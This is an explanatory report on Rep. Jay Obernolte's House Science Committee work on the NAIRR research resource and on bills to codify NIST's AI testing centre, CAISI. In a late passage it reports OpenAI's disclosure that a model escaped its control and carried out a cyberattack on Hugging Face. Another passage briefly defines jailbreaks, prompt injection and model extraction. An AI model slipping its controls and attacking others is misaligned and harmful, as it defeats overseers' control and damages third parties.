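# Jay Obernolte's House Science Committee work on AI research, NAIRR and NIST

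## What is Jay Obernolte's role on the House Science Committee?

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, entered the US House of Representatives in January 2021. Since February 2025 he has chaired the Research and Technology Subcommittee of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the Science Committee). Much of his work there concerns two federal AI projects. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a shared pool of computing power, data and tools for researchers, which the government has run as a pilot since January 2024. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Both projects exist by executive decision, so a later administration could close them without asking Congress. Obernolte wants to codify them in law.

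He came to the subject as a programmer. He earned a degree in engineering and applied science from Caltech in 1992 and a master's in artificial intelligence from UCLA in 1997, and he owns FarSight Studios, a video game developer he started in 1990. His AI degree predates today's language models by some two decades, so it is better evidence that he can follow a technical argument than that he has special knowledge of current systems. He also holds a doctorate in public administration. His dissertation was on budget conflict between the executive and the legislature, which has been relevant to overseeing science agencies in 2025 and 2026.

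### From the oversight subcommittee to the research chair

By June 2021, in his first term, Obernolte was the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Science Committee's oversight subcommittee, which investigates how agencies and programmes perform. Democrats held the House at the time. Republicans won it in the next election, and Obernolte chaired the subcommittee in 2023 and 2024.

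His early AI bill, H.R. 3844, the Fellowships and Traineeships for Early-Career AI Researchers Act, dates from the first of those periods. It would have directed the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much American academic research, to make grants for graduate fellowships in AI research and for graduate students to do AI research in government or industry. In the House Science Committee's announcement of the bill, Obernolte argued that the United States was behind China and other countries in producing highly skilled computer scientists. He introduced it with Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, and the committee's chairwoman and senior Republican. His later research bills are similar in that they give a science agency a task, put no duties on companies, and have Democratic partners.

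In 2024, the House leaders of both parties set up a Bipartisan House AI Task Force, led by Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The task force could study AI and make recommendations but could not approve bills. It published its report in December 2024. In a January 2026 opening statement published by House Science Committee Republicans, Obernolte said the report contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations, on subjects ranging from AI education in schools to computing power for researchers. Two of the recommendations became his agenda on the Science Committee. They were that Congress should codify NAIRR and that the government should strengthen the science of AI evaluation and standards, meaning the methods for measuring what an AI model does and how safely it does it.

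The committee named him chair of the Research and Technology subcommittee a few weeks after the report. His office's announcement, *Rep. Jay Obernolte Named Chairman of Key Science Subcommittee* (2025), dated 4 February, mentioned AI and science education as areas he planned to work on. He gave more specific priorities at a Washington technology conference that month. According to FedScoop's *California Republican looks to codify NAIRR, establish select committee on AI*, he wanted to reintroduce the CREATE AI Act, which would codify NAIRR, and to get the House to form a select committee on AI, a special committee devoted to that one subject. Codifying NAIRR was somewhat urgent because the pilot originated in President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump had just revoked.

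Obernolte told Axios in February 2025 that established committees feared losing jurisdiction to the select committee. He said he did not mind if two or three of them reviewed a bill afterward, so long as the House had "a nucleus to get it launched". He worried that no one would turn the task force's recommendations into bills, because the recommendations fall under many committees and the task force had finished its report. NAIRR and AI evaluation were easier to pursue because both fell largely within his own subcommittee's jurisdiction.

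The change of president affected these two projects less than the loss of the executive order suggested. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 backed continuing NAIRR and assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Obernolte emphasized this overlap in his January 2026 statement. It supports his claim that the ideas have support in both parties, though an administration's plan can be dropped just as an executive order can.

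### What the chair can and cannot do

Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, chairs the full Science Committee, though some press reports mistakenly give Obernolte that title. The full committee's chair decides which bills it votes on, so a subcommittee chair has to persuade him to bring a bill up.

Obernolte's subcommittee covers federal research policy, and three bodies recur in its AI work:

- NSF pays for research at universities and runs the NAIRR pilot.
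- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department, and CAISI is part of it. NIST is non-regulatory: it publishes standards and test methods, and companies choose whether to use them.
- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), under its director Michael Kratsios, advises the president and coordinates science policy across agencies. It steers the AI Action Plan.

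The Energy Department is also relevant to computing power. Its national laboratories house Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, three of the world's fastest supercomputers, as Babin noted in his January 2026 statement for House Science Committee Republicans. The full committee has jurisdiction over the department, but energy has its own subcommittee.

As chair, Obernolte picks the topics of hearings, has the main say over witnesses and questions officials in public, as he did with Kratsios in January 2026. Hearings don't change the law, but they put officials' answers on the record and show colleagues and agencies which bills the chair means to push. He can also write bills and negotiate their text with Babin, Democrats and the agencies that would carry them out. Any member may introduce a bill, but a chair's bill is more likely to get a hearing and a vote.

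The House Appropriations Committee, on which Obernolte does not sit, writes the bills that fund NSF, NIST and OSTP, so his post gives him no money to hand out. The Science Committee also cannot impose rules on AI companies on its own. It can tell NIST to write a standard for testing models, but a bill requiring developers to meet that standard would go to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles most regulation of business. Obernolte is a member of that committee but not its chair. This split partly explains why he has put research and evaluation into one set of bills and kept the contested questions about regulation for a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

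House Republicans also elected Obernolte their policy chair in April 2026. McCarthy and Hill (2026) reported in *House Republicans tap Obernolte for policy role* that his only rival had withdrawn the day before the vote. As policy chair, he helps develop policy for House Republicans in general. The post adds to his influence over colleagues but gives him no further power over bills in the Science Committee.

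### How a bill becomes law, and where the money comes from

After a member introduces a House bill, the Speaker refers it to the committee or committees that cover its subject. Most bills never get a markup, a meeting at which committee members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full House. The committee holds one if its chair wants to take up the bill.

After a markup, the bill waits for time on the House floor, which the majority party's leaders control. They can bring up an uncontroversial bill under a fast procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds vote of those voting. Other bills need a simple majority. A bill that passes goes to the Senate, where a committee usually examines it and most legislation needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Both chambers must pass identical text. The president can then sign or veto the bill, and Congress can override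 a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Science bills often become law as part of a larger bill that Congress feels obliged to pass. The Science Committee led the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which directed federal agencies to support AI research and became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. A research bill that has cleared its committee but gone no further may therefore still become law late in the year if its sponsors can attach it to a larger bill.

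The Science Committee's bills are authorizations, which create a programme, define its duties and may cap spending on it. Congress provides the money through a separate law, normally annual, called an appropriation. It can authorize a large sum and then appropriate little or none of it. It authorized far more for NSF in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 than it has since appropriated. If Congress codified NAIRR, NSF would have a legal duty to run it, but NAIRR's size would still depend on donations and each year's budget.

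In the last two years, doubts have also arisen about whether agencies spend what Congress appropriates. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* (2026) described how Congress mostly rejected the administration's proposed deep cuts to science agencies, after which the administration appeared to withhold funds at several of them, including NSF. Obernolte had told Axios in February 2025 that he was "a deep believer" in federal funding of basic science, and predicted that the cuts would eventually prove to have fallen on wasteful spending. Democrats on his committee disagree. The dispute matters for his own projects because both are housed in agencies whose budgets a president of his own party has tried to shrink.

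The last constraint is that a bill lapses if it does not become law before the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. The present Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors may reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts again in a committee with new members and perhaps a new majority. Obernolte has already faced this once, when an earlier CREATE AI Act cleared committees in both the House and the Senate in the previous Congress but went no further and lapsed.

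### The 2026 election and the future of the chair

Obernolte kept his seat in November 2026 by a smaller margin than expected. The Associated Press called his race on 16 November, the last in the state to be called (Miller, *5 races that changed the face of California's congressional delegation*, 2026). He is one of four Republicans left among California's 52 House members, after a new congressional map helped Democrats win the other 48 seats.

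His party did much worse. By 24 November, Democrats had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, with three races still open, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). They also won 56 Senate seats and will take control of both chambers in January.

The majority party in the House chairs every committee and subcommittee. When Democrats last took the House from Republicans, they gave all five Science subcommittee chairs to Democrats who were new to the committee, according to Thomas's *House Science Committee Debuts New Leadership* (2019). Obernolte will therefore lose the Research and Technology chair when the new Congress begins. Republicans could choose him as the subcommittee's ranking member, which would give him a prominent place at hearings and a part in negotiations, but not control of the agenda. His term as policy chair also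 ends with this Congress, because House Republicans elected him only for the remainder of the 119th, according to a statement from his predecessor, Kevin Hern, on Capitol Releases.

Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, is likely to be the next chair of the full committee. She announced her bid the morning after the election in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026). Her first aim is to investigate what the administration has done to federal science. She also wants AI regulation that leaves room for innovation. She told FedScoop that her three legislative priorities include AI, quantum technology and fusion, but conceded that politics might make AI harder to legislate on than the other two.

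Obernolte's bills are therefore less hopeless than the loss of the chair might suggest. Lofgren told FedScoop that she wants laws "more prescriptive on how money is spent", so that agencies have less freedom to drop what Congress has asked for. A statute requiring NSF to run NAIRR would roughly fit that description. Democrats will also need some Republican votes, because they are four short of 60 in the Senate and well short, in both chambers, of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump. Obernolte already writes AI bills with Democrats, so he could be useful to them, but from January they will decide whether his bills get a markup.

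## What would the CREATE AI Act build, and why does Obernolte want it?

Training advanced AI models takes a lot of computing power, and Obernolte expects it to take more. At the Science Committee's markup on 25 June 2026, he warned that advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He wants universities to keep doing it too, so he has proposed H.R. 2385, the Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence (CREATE AI) Act, which would give NAIRR a basis in law.

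When Obernolte introduced the bill in 2025, he talked more about opportunity. He said in a statement quoted in Nextgov's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* that the tools for developing AI were "out of reach for most Americans". In another statement, published by FedScoop, he named students, start-ups and small businesses among those he hoped to help. Broadening access calls for a somewhat different programme from keeping universities in advanced research, because it can be done by giving many users a little computing power, while advanced research requires giving a lot to a fairly small number of teams.

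### The pilot that NSF already runs

The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that Congress created, recommended a shared research resource, and a Stanford institute developed the idea further, according to Senator Martin Heinrich's office in *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation*. A federal task force published a plan for it in January 2023. NSF opened the pilot a year later under President Biden's executive order and kept it running after President Trump revoked the order, as an NSF spokesman confirmed in FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*.

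Through NAIRR, NSF matches researchers with computers, datasets and AI models that federal agencies, universities and companies already have. The corporate partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). By NSF's count, the pilot had supported over 800 research projects and had more than 25 private partners by September 2026. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, put the number of research teams and educators at about 900, across all 50 states.

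Those figures show that the pilot has reached many people, but not how much computing power a typical team received or what it discovered. NSF also said in its announcement that the pilot had demonstrated demand, but didn't give the number of applications it had rejected. That number would help a great deal in judging how much larger NAIRR should be.

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. NSF had begun planning for something more lasting, and in 2025 it invited bids to run an operations centre. On 1 September 2026 it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center to build a single NAIRR website, coordinate the suppliers and help users. The award is worth $35 million over five years. It pays for running NAIRR, not for research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence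 Research Resource*.

NSF funds computers and data systems through other programmes. It plans to spend nearly half a billion dollars on Horizon, a machine in Texas that will be the country's largest academic supercomputer, according to The Daily Texan's *NSF awards University nearly half million dollars to contribute to supercomputer project* (2026). In July 2026 NSF put $83 million into data systems, one of which will connect scientific data repositories to NAIRR, according to CHTC (2026). In August it announced a $100 million programme for state and regional AI computing hubs, which will coordinate with NAIRR.

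### What the bill set out to create

Obernolte's CREATE AI Act is a new version of H.R. 5077, a 2023 bill led by Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican. The Science Committee approved the earlier bill by voice vote in September 2024. At that markup, the committee's chairman argued that authorizing NAIRR would let valuable research continue, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science Space and Technology Committee*. After Eshoo retired from Congress, Obernolte and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the new version on 26 March 2025.

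The *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give NSF's director one year from enactment to establish NAIRR. OSTP's director would chair a steering subcommittee of officials from several agencies. The subcommittee would approve the operating plan, review the budget and measure the results every year. A programme office inside NSF, with at least three full-time staff, would hold a competition to choose an "operating entity", a nongovernmental organization or group of them that would run NAIRR from day to day. The office would review the operator's work at least once a year and replace the operator if the work was unsatisfactory.

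Subject to appropriations, NAIRR would have to offer:

- computing power, both on research machines and through commercial cloud services, along with structured access to AI models;
- curated datasets and a "data commons" where researchers could share data, code and models;
- training materials and technical support;
- access to testbeds, which are set-ups for measuring and comparing AI systems, in coordination with NIST.

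Researchers, teachers and students in the United States would qualify to use the NAIRR if they belonged to a university, a nonprofit, a federal agency, a federally funded research centre or a small business that has received federal funding. The directors of NSF and OSTP could add other categories. Large technology companies would not qualify on their own account, and a start-up with only private investors would qualify only if the directors added a category that covered it. The bill is therefore less generous to start-ups than Obernolte's statement might suggest. The 2025 text also barred anyone who worked or acted for the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

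The main change from the 2023 bill was a short funding section that would let NAIRR accept cash, services and property from the private sector. In *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced*, the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents academic computer scientists, attributed both this section and the lack of any authorized sum to the tight federal budget.

### How a university group would use it

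Suppose a university group wants to find out why a language model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. The group needs to retrain a mid-sized model many times with small changes, but the university has no computing cluster. The researchers qualify for NAIRR because they work at an American university. They would describe the project on the NAIRR website and request computing time and perhaps a medical dataset.

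The 2025 text would have given this group an advantage. It required NAIRR to give a "significant percentage" of its computing power to projects mainly about matters such as safety, privacy, ethics and security, and to consider those projects first when demand exceeded supply. The version the committee approved in June 2026 contains neither rule, so the group would compete under whatever policies the operator adopted.

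If the application succeeded, the group would get time on a university supercomputer or a company's cloud, and training in how to use it. NSF could charge fees but would have to offer a free tier, whose size would depend on appropriations and demand. A group that used up its free allowance might be able to buy more at cost. No version of the bill guarantees anyone a minimum amount. NAIRR would provide computing and data but not salaries, so the group would need a separate grant to pay its students.

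### The rewrite of June 2026

At the markup, Obernolte offered a substitute for the whole bill. House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) changed who runs NAIRR and whether NSF has to create it, though the committee described these in its record as "conforming and technical changes". Senators had introduced their own version, U.S. Congress' *CREATE AI Act* (2026), two months before the markup, and the three texts differ on several points.

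| | House bill, March 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | House substitute, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When NSF must create NAIRR | Within one year | Within one year | If its director finds the pilot successful; no deadline |
| Who oversees it | OSTP-led subcommittee and NSF programme office | NSF programme office | NSF director |
| Outside operator | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Priority for safety and ethics projects | Yes | No | No |
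| Private contributions | Cash, services and property | In kind | In kind |
| Sum authorized | None | None | None |

Some of these changes are sensible cleanup. NSF can manage NAIRR without a White House subcommittee, and it chose an operator in September without waiting for a law. The condition about the pilot is harder to defend, because the substitute does not define success or set a deadline for the director to decide. NSF already calls the pilot successful, so its current leaders would probably make the finding, but a future director who disliked NAIRR could never make it. Protecting NAIRR from that sort of decision is the main reason to codify it.

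The substitute also replaces the ban on individuals who work for certain governments with a rule that a qualifying institution may not operate in a "foreign country of concern", a category that includes China. Read literally, the rule could exclude an American university with a campus in China, including all its researchers in the United States. NSF would presumably have to decide what "operate" means.

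Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, won a small addition by voice vote. The substitute directed NSF to write guidelines encouraging open-source tools for administering NAIRR. The House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) extended the guidelines to resources that others contribute, and added that everything should work across platforms where practicable. Suppliers would not have to follow the guidelines, but if they did, the university group in the example could move its work to another company's cloud with less rewriting.

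### Where the bill stands

The committee approved the amended bill 29–0. LegiScan's *US HB2385* lists 35 sponsors, 26 of them Democrats, and in early September 2026 it still showed the committee vote as the latest action. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said after the markup that she hoped the House would take up this bill and the others before the end of the Congress.

Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democrats Martin Heinrich and Cory Booker introduced the Senate bill, S. 4441. In *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*, the engineering society ASME expected the Senate Commerce Committee to consider it within weeks. BillTrack50's record from June showed no action on the bill beyond referral to that committee. By then Republican Jon Husted and Democrat Chuck Schumer had joined as sponsors.

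With so little of this Congress left, the act's most plausible route is as part of a larger bill. CRA thought in 2025 that it would need one. Obernolte has put NAIRR into two broader proposals, the Great American AI Act and H.R. 8516. He and Ted Lieu introduced H.R. 8516 in April 2026, and it combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). Neither looks likely to pass quickly, because the Great American AI Act ties NAIRR to a fight over state AI laws and the Speaker referred H.R. 8516 to seven committees. An annual spending or defence bill would be a better option, but the House and Senate would first have to agree on whether to require NSF to create NAIRR or let it decide for itself.

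### Does NAIRR need a law, and would this one be enough?

NAIRR has operated without a statute so far, and NSF has signed a five-year agreement to run it, so the need for a law is less urgent than it seemed in early 2025. But an agency can cancel its own awards. NSF began terminating large numbers of grants in April 2025, after the Department of Government Efficiency judged them too focused on diversity. Government Executive reported that the cancelled work included research on deepfake detection and other AI topics. A statute would be harder to undo than an agency agreement, especially a statute without the condition in the June text.

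Funding is the larger problem. CRA warned that if Congress created NAIRR but appropriated nothing for it, NSF would have to take money from its other work, and private donations would be unlikely to fill the gap. The sponsors had already said, in the announcement that Nextgov quoted, that donated resources would spare the government a "massive new federal expenditure". NSF could probably comply with the June text by running a very small NAIRR, since the free tier depends on what Congress provides. NSF would then be less likely to take money from other research, but applicants would get less computing power.

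Other bills have specified funding amounts. H.R. 8516 would authorize $300 million a year for AI research and data-centre energy programmes at the Energy Department, according to PolicyRisk's *HR8516*. Heinrich put $30 million for NAIRR itself into a Senate spending bill for fiscal 2025, but Congress mostly extended the previous year's budget instead.

Obernolte has done little in public to settle the question. The cancelled AI grants are hard to reconcile with his prediction to Axios that the administration's science cuts would fall on waste. At the June markup he proposed, then withdrew, a fivefold increase in CAISI's authorized funding, and he offered no funding amendment for NAIRR. In July the White House's top science official told lawmakers that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027, even as the government pledged $5 billion for AI in science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges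 $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). NAIRR might benefit from that shift, but many of the researchers who use it could lose the grants that pay for their time.

NAIRR relies on companies, which is awkward for a programme meant to reduce dependence on them. A company can stop contributing, and a researcher looking for flaws in its model may need its permission to use it. Having more than 25 partners reduces the risk that any one could cripple NAIRR, and the publicly funded machines reduce it further. The industry does not seem to regard NAIRR as a threat. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for technology companies, among the supporters.

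NAIRR also overlaps somewhat with the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The Energy Department leads the mission, using its laboratories' supercomputers and data to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Ashley Atkins, the deputy director of NAIRR's new operations centre, told Bruch that the centre supports the mission by giving the wider research community access to computing and data. Atkins has an obvious interest in saying so, but the division of labour is reasonable, since Genesis works on problems the government has chosen, while NAIRR also supports researchers' own ideas and university teaching. They could still compete for time on the same machines. Under the June text, the Energy Department must support NAIRR "as practicable and appropriate", which lets the department decide how much to share.

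The hardest objection to answer is scale. Horizon will cost about half a billion dollars over several years and serve many fields of science, while the largest technology companies each spend tens of billions a year on data centres. NAIRR will not let a university train a frontier model. Its supporters can fairly reply that academics can do useful work without training one, because testing models, studying how they work and trying out new training methods on smaller ones all take far less computing power. Booker made a version of this argument when he said that high costs had pushed too many researchers to the sidelines. NAIRR can bring some of them back, but it is much less likely to stop the most advanced work from happening behind closed doors, the danger Obernolte described in June.

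## What has Obernolte proposed for the AI centre at NIST?

Obernolte has sponsored two bills, H.R. 9497 in 2024 and H.R. 9363 in 2026, to write the government's centre for testing AI models into law. Both would keep the centre at NIST, and neither would let it give orders to companies. The second bill differs mainly in that the centre's work would be focused on security, especially national security, rather than on the safety and reliability of AI in general.

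### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to assess the risks of AI and write guidance on reducing them. By September 2024 it was working with a consortium of more than 200 companies and other organizations, according to FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills*. Their work included red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Congress gave the institute only $10 million for 2024 while cutting NIST's overall budget by nearly 12%, and a federal technology fund added a one-off $10 million that July.

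The institute continued under the new president with a new name and mission statement, MeriTalk noted. Kratsios told Obernolte's subcommittee in January 2026 that the administration had reframed the safety institute as a body focused on standards and innovation. He welcomed the change, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026).

CAISI still evaluates models and works with companies on ways to measure them. In autumn 2025 it reported on what models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, meant for American national security. Obernolte praised the report in *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*. Such evaluations help agencies and businesses that are deciding whether to use a foreign model but lack the staff to test it themselves.

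The centre also has partners that build tests. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) used slightly different initials for the centre, so its name may have changed again.

### Obernolte's case for a statute

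In February 2025, soon after President Trump revoked the Biden order on AI, Obernolte said he would try again to codify the AI Safety Institute, as Baksh reported in *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST* (2025). He explained his reasons most fully at the January 2026 hearing, where he said that the Biden and Trump administrations had each had such a body and that the two performed many of the same functions. He called it "unhealthy" for every new administration to "spin up a brand new agency" when the mission is long-term and needs continuity. He also wanted other regulators to be able to use the centre's evaluations instead of each inventing their own.

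He then asked Kratsios whether Congress should codify CAISI as part of the national AI strategy. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) of the hearing shows that Kratsios did not answer directly. He called CAISI a very important part of the AI agenda and said it should concentrate on standards, which he said NIST is "really good at". Obernolte thanked him and moved on to the next questioner. The exchange shows that the White House valued the centre, but Kratsios did not endorse a law to codify it.

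Obernolte and Kratsios also described the centre's history differently. Obernolte's argument depends on CAISI being a continuation of the institute, while Kratsios presented the change of focus as an achievement. Both are partly right, since the centre kept testing models but stopped presenting safety as its main purpose. A statute could settle the centre's purpose, so the wording of Obernolte's bills matters.

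### The 2024 bill

Obernolte introduced H.R. 9497, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), on 9 September 2024 with Ted Lieu, his partner on the House AI task force, and Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, then the Science Committee's leaders. The bill would have created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability at NIST to do the work of the AI Safety Institute. Its stated aim was American leadership in evaluating the "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety" of AI systems.

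The centre would have advanced the science of measuring those qualities and helped outside groups develop voluntary standards. The bill listed activities that the centre could take up, such as:

- tracking what AI systems can and cannot do over time;
- researching test methods, including red-teaming;
- advising other federal agencies on managing AI risks;
- working with standards bodies abroad.

It also required NIST to study how AI could endanger economic or national security, and to set up a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups. Obernolte emphasized at the markup that the standards would be voluntary and based on consensus. The bill posed little threat to companies, which could benefit from common tests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and Scale AI all endorsed it, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024).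 So did Carnegie Mellon University and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.

The law firm DLA Piper, in *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024), called Lofgren's remarks on the bill the "only note of dissension" at the markup. She supported the bill but said its $10 million for 2025 "significantly underfunds" the work it would authorize. She also disliked dropping the AI Safety Institute's name, which she thought would cause confusion at home and abroad.

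Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, pointed out that Britain had put over $100 million into its own institute and that Canada had pledged $50 million. She offered an amendment to remove the $10 million funding figure, then withdrew it. Lucas replied that the sum was more than enough for the time being and that removing the figure would amount to a blank cheque. The committee accepted two smaller amendments, according to the record published by Tech Policy Press. One added labour unions to the groups the centre would work with, and the other added privacy and confidentiality to the subjects it would cover.

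The Senate's broader bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, would also have created testbeds, a prize competition and a programme of international collaboration. A spokesperson for the House committee's Republicans told FedScoop that the House bill left these out because they were already part of NIST's core work. Democratic staff thought the larger difference was in how the two bills treated AI safety and misuse, but expected the chambers to be able to resolve it. The House committee approved H.R. 9497 by voice vote on 11 September but took no further action on it, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

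### What H.R. 9363 would have the centre do

Obernolte did not introduce a successor, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), until 18 June 2026. His cosponsors included Foushee and Babin. A week later the committee adopted his rewritten text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

The new text calls CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It describes the centre's work as measuring AI risks, "including national security risks and economic security risks", helping companies and agencies share information about them, and supporting American leadership in AI. Safety, which the 2024 bill named as a goal, is missing from both the purpose and the list of duties. The new bill requires the centre to perform its main tasks, while much of the 2024 list was optional.

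One of those tasks is to evaluate and improve defences against attacks on AI systems. Such attacks include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards; prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read; and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers.

The centre would also offer developers voluntary agreements. A company that signed one could have its model tested for risks to national or economic security, including its potential to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some tests would be classified. This is one of the better reasons for the government to do the testing, since a company usually cannot judge whether its model's advice on a nerve agent is accurate without information it is not allowed to see.

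Companies in China and other countries the bill treats as foreign adversaries could not sign agreements, but the centre would still evaluate their models and compare the models' abilities with those of American models. DeepSeek's models are an obvious candidate for this testing.

Standards come lower on the centre's list of duties than Kratsios's January answer might have suggested. The centre would help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards and would check whether companies were using them. The June draft would also have required the centre to publish standards itself, after consulting developers, but the substitute removed that duty. NIST's laboratories would therefore lead on standards, while CAISI concentrated on testing.

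The centre would have 180 days to define which AI systems the bill covers, working with OSTP, the Director of National Intelligence and the federal cybersecurity agency. The earlier draft used the term "covered frontier system", but the substitute covers AI systems with national or economic security implications, which could include a small model designed for biology as well as a large general one. The change is sensible because a model can be dangerous in one field without being among the most capable overall.

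### What the centre could not do

Suppose an American developer signs an agreement and CAISI finds that the developer's new model gives useful help with a cyberattack on a power grid. CAISI could tell the company and suggest a fix. It could also send its assessment directly to the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy. It could not delay the model's release or fine the company, because the bill gives it no regulatory or enforcement power.

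If the company also gave CAISI its internal test records, the centre could not publish them without the company's consent, and the public could not obtain them through a freedom-of-information request. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use them to regulate the company's related activities. The 2024 bill had a similar ban on regulatory use but did not require this degree of secrecy.

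There is a good case for these protections, because companies can refuse to take part and would have less reason to be candid if a regulator could use their own records against them. The drawback is that officials might know about a serious danger and be unable to use the best evidence of it, and the bill contains no exception for emergencies. It also leaves some doubt about whether the protections cover the centre's own test results. The director may publish evaluations, but a company could argue that a result depended on confidential information it had supplied.

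The section creating the centre would expire five years after enactment, which is in tension with Obernolte's argument that the centre's mission needs continuity. A fixed end date, though, makes Congress reconsider the centre's duties in a fast-changing field. The centre might survive the expiry, since it exists without a statute today, but it would again depend on whichever administration was in office.

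### Money and staff

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call. That matches the amount for each of the previous two years. Obernolte has proposed several larger amounts. The highest is in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), the broad discussion draft that he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released two weeks before he introduced H.R. 9363.

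| | Authorized funding | Limit on specially paid experts | Ends after |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9497 (2024) | $10 million for 2025 | 15 across NIST, under existing law | Six years |
| H.R. 9363 (2026) | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | 15 at the centre | Five years |
| Great American AI Act (2026) | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | None | Three years |

The figures are not directly comparable, because the Great American AI Act would also have the centre oversee audits of AI developers. It would let the centre collect fees from the auditors and large developers, up to the cost of the work. The centre could spend the fees without waiting for Congress to appropriate them. H.R. 9363 includes no fees, so under that bill the centre would rely on annual appropriations.

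Obernolte does not think $20 million is enough even for the shorter list of duties. At the June 2026 markup, he called his bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed and that the right figure would be clearer when the bill was ready for the House floor.

Babin said in his opening statement, published by the House Science Committee, that the right figure might be higher than the amendments proposed. But he did not want to endanger the bill's progress, and he promised to work with the sponsors on the amount. He did not say where he expected opposition. A fivefold increase would probably have made the bill harder to pass because the House majority had been looking for spending cuts.

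Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on "critical technical experts". H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Department hire up to 15 of these experts for the centre outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. The centre could employ other staff on ordinary terms. Obernolte acknowledged that he did not know the right number here either. The cap could be as much of a problem as the budget, since 15 such salaries would come to less than $5 million a year. AI companies pay experienced researchers far more than the vice president's salary, so the centre would struggle to recruit even with the exemption.

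At a hearing in July, Kratsios similarly told Obernolte that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" and needed to attract talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He described their work as testing and evaluating models, a broader role than the focus on standards he had urged in January. Obernolte said the centre would probably need close to $100 million a year. He cited OpenAI's disclosure that week that it had lost control of one of its models, which then carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools.

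Kratsios's support helps Obernolte, but it does not commit the White House to anything specific, because Kratsios did not endorse a figure. Even the bill's $20 million would be double what Congress has been appropriating.

Obernolte has said less about people leaving NIST. Democrats used the January 2026 hearing to ask how turnover in the federal workforce would affect the administration's AI plans, according to GovExec's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026). Stevens told the subcommittee that the 2026 budget cut $325 million from NIST and eliminated 500 jobs in its laboratory programme, and that the government was losing talent and institutional knowledge. Obernolte chaired the hearing, and his own questions were about state AI laws and codifying CAISI. His hiring amendment in June would have helped the centre recruit specialists, but it would not have restored jobs elsewhere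 in NIST, whose laboratories the centre is supposed to support.

### The committee vote and the centre's future

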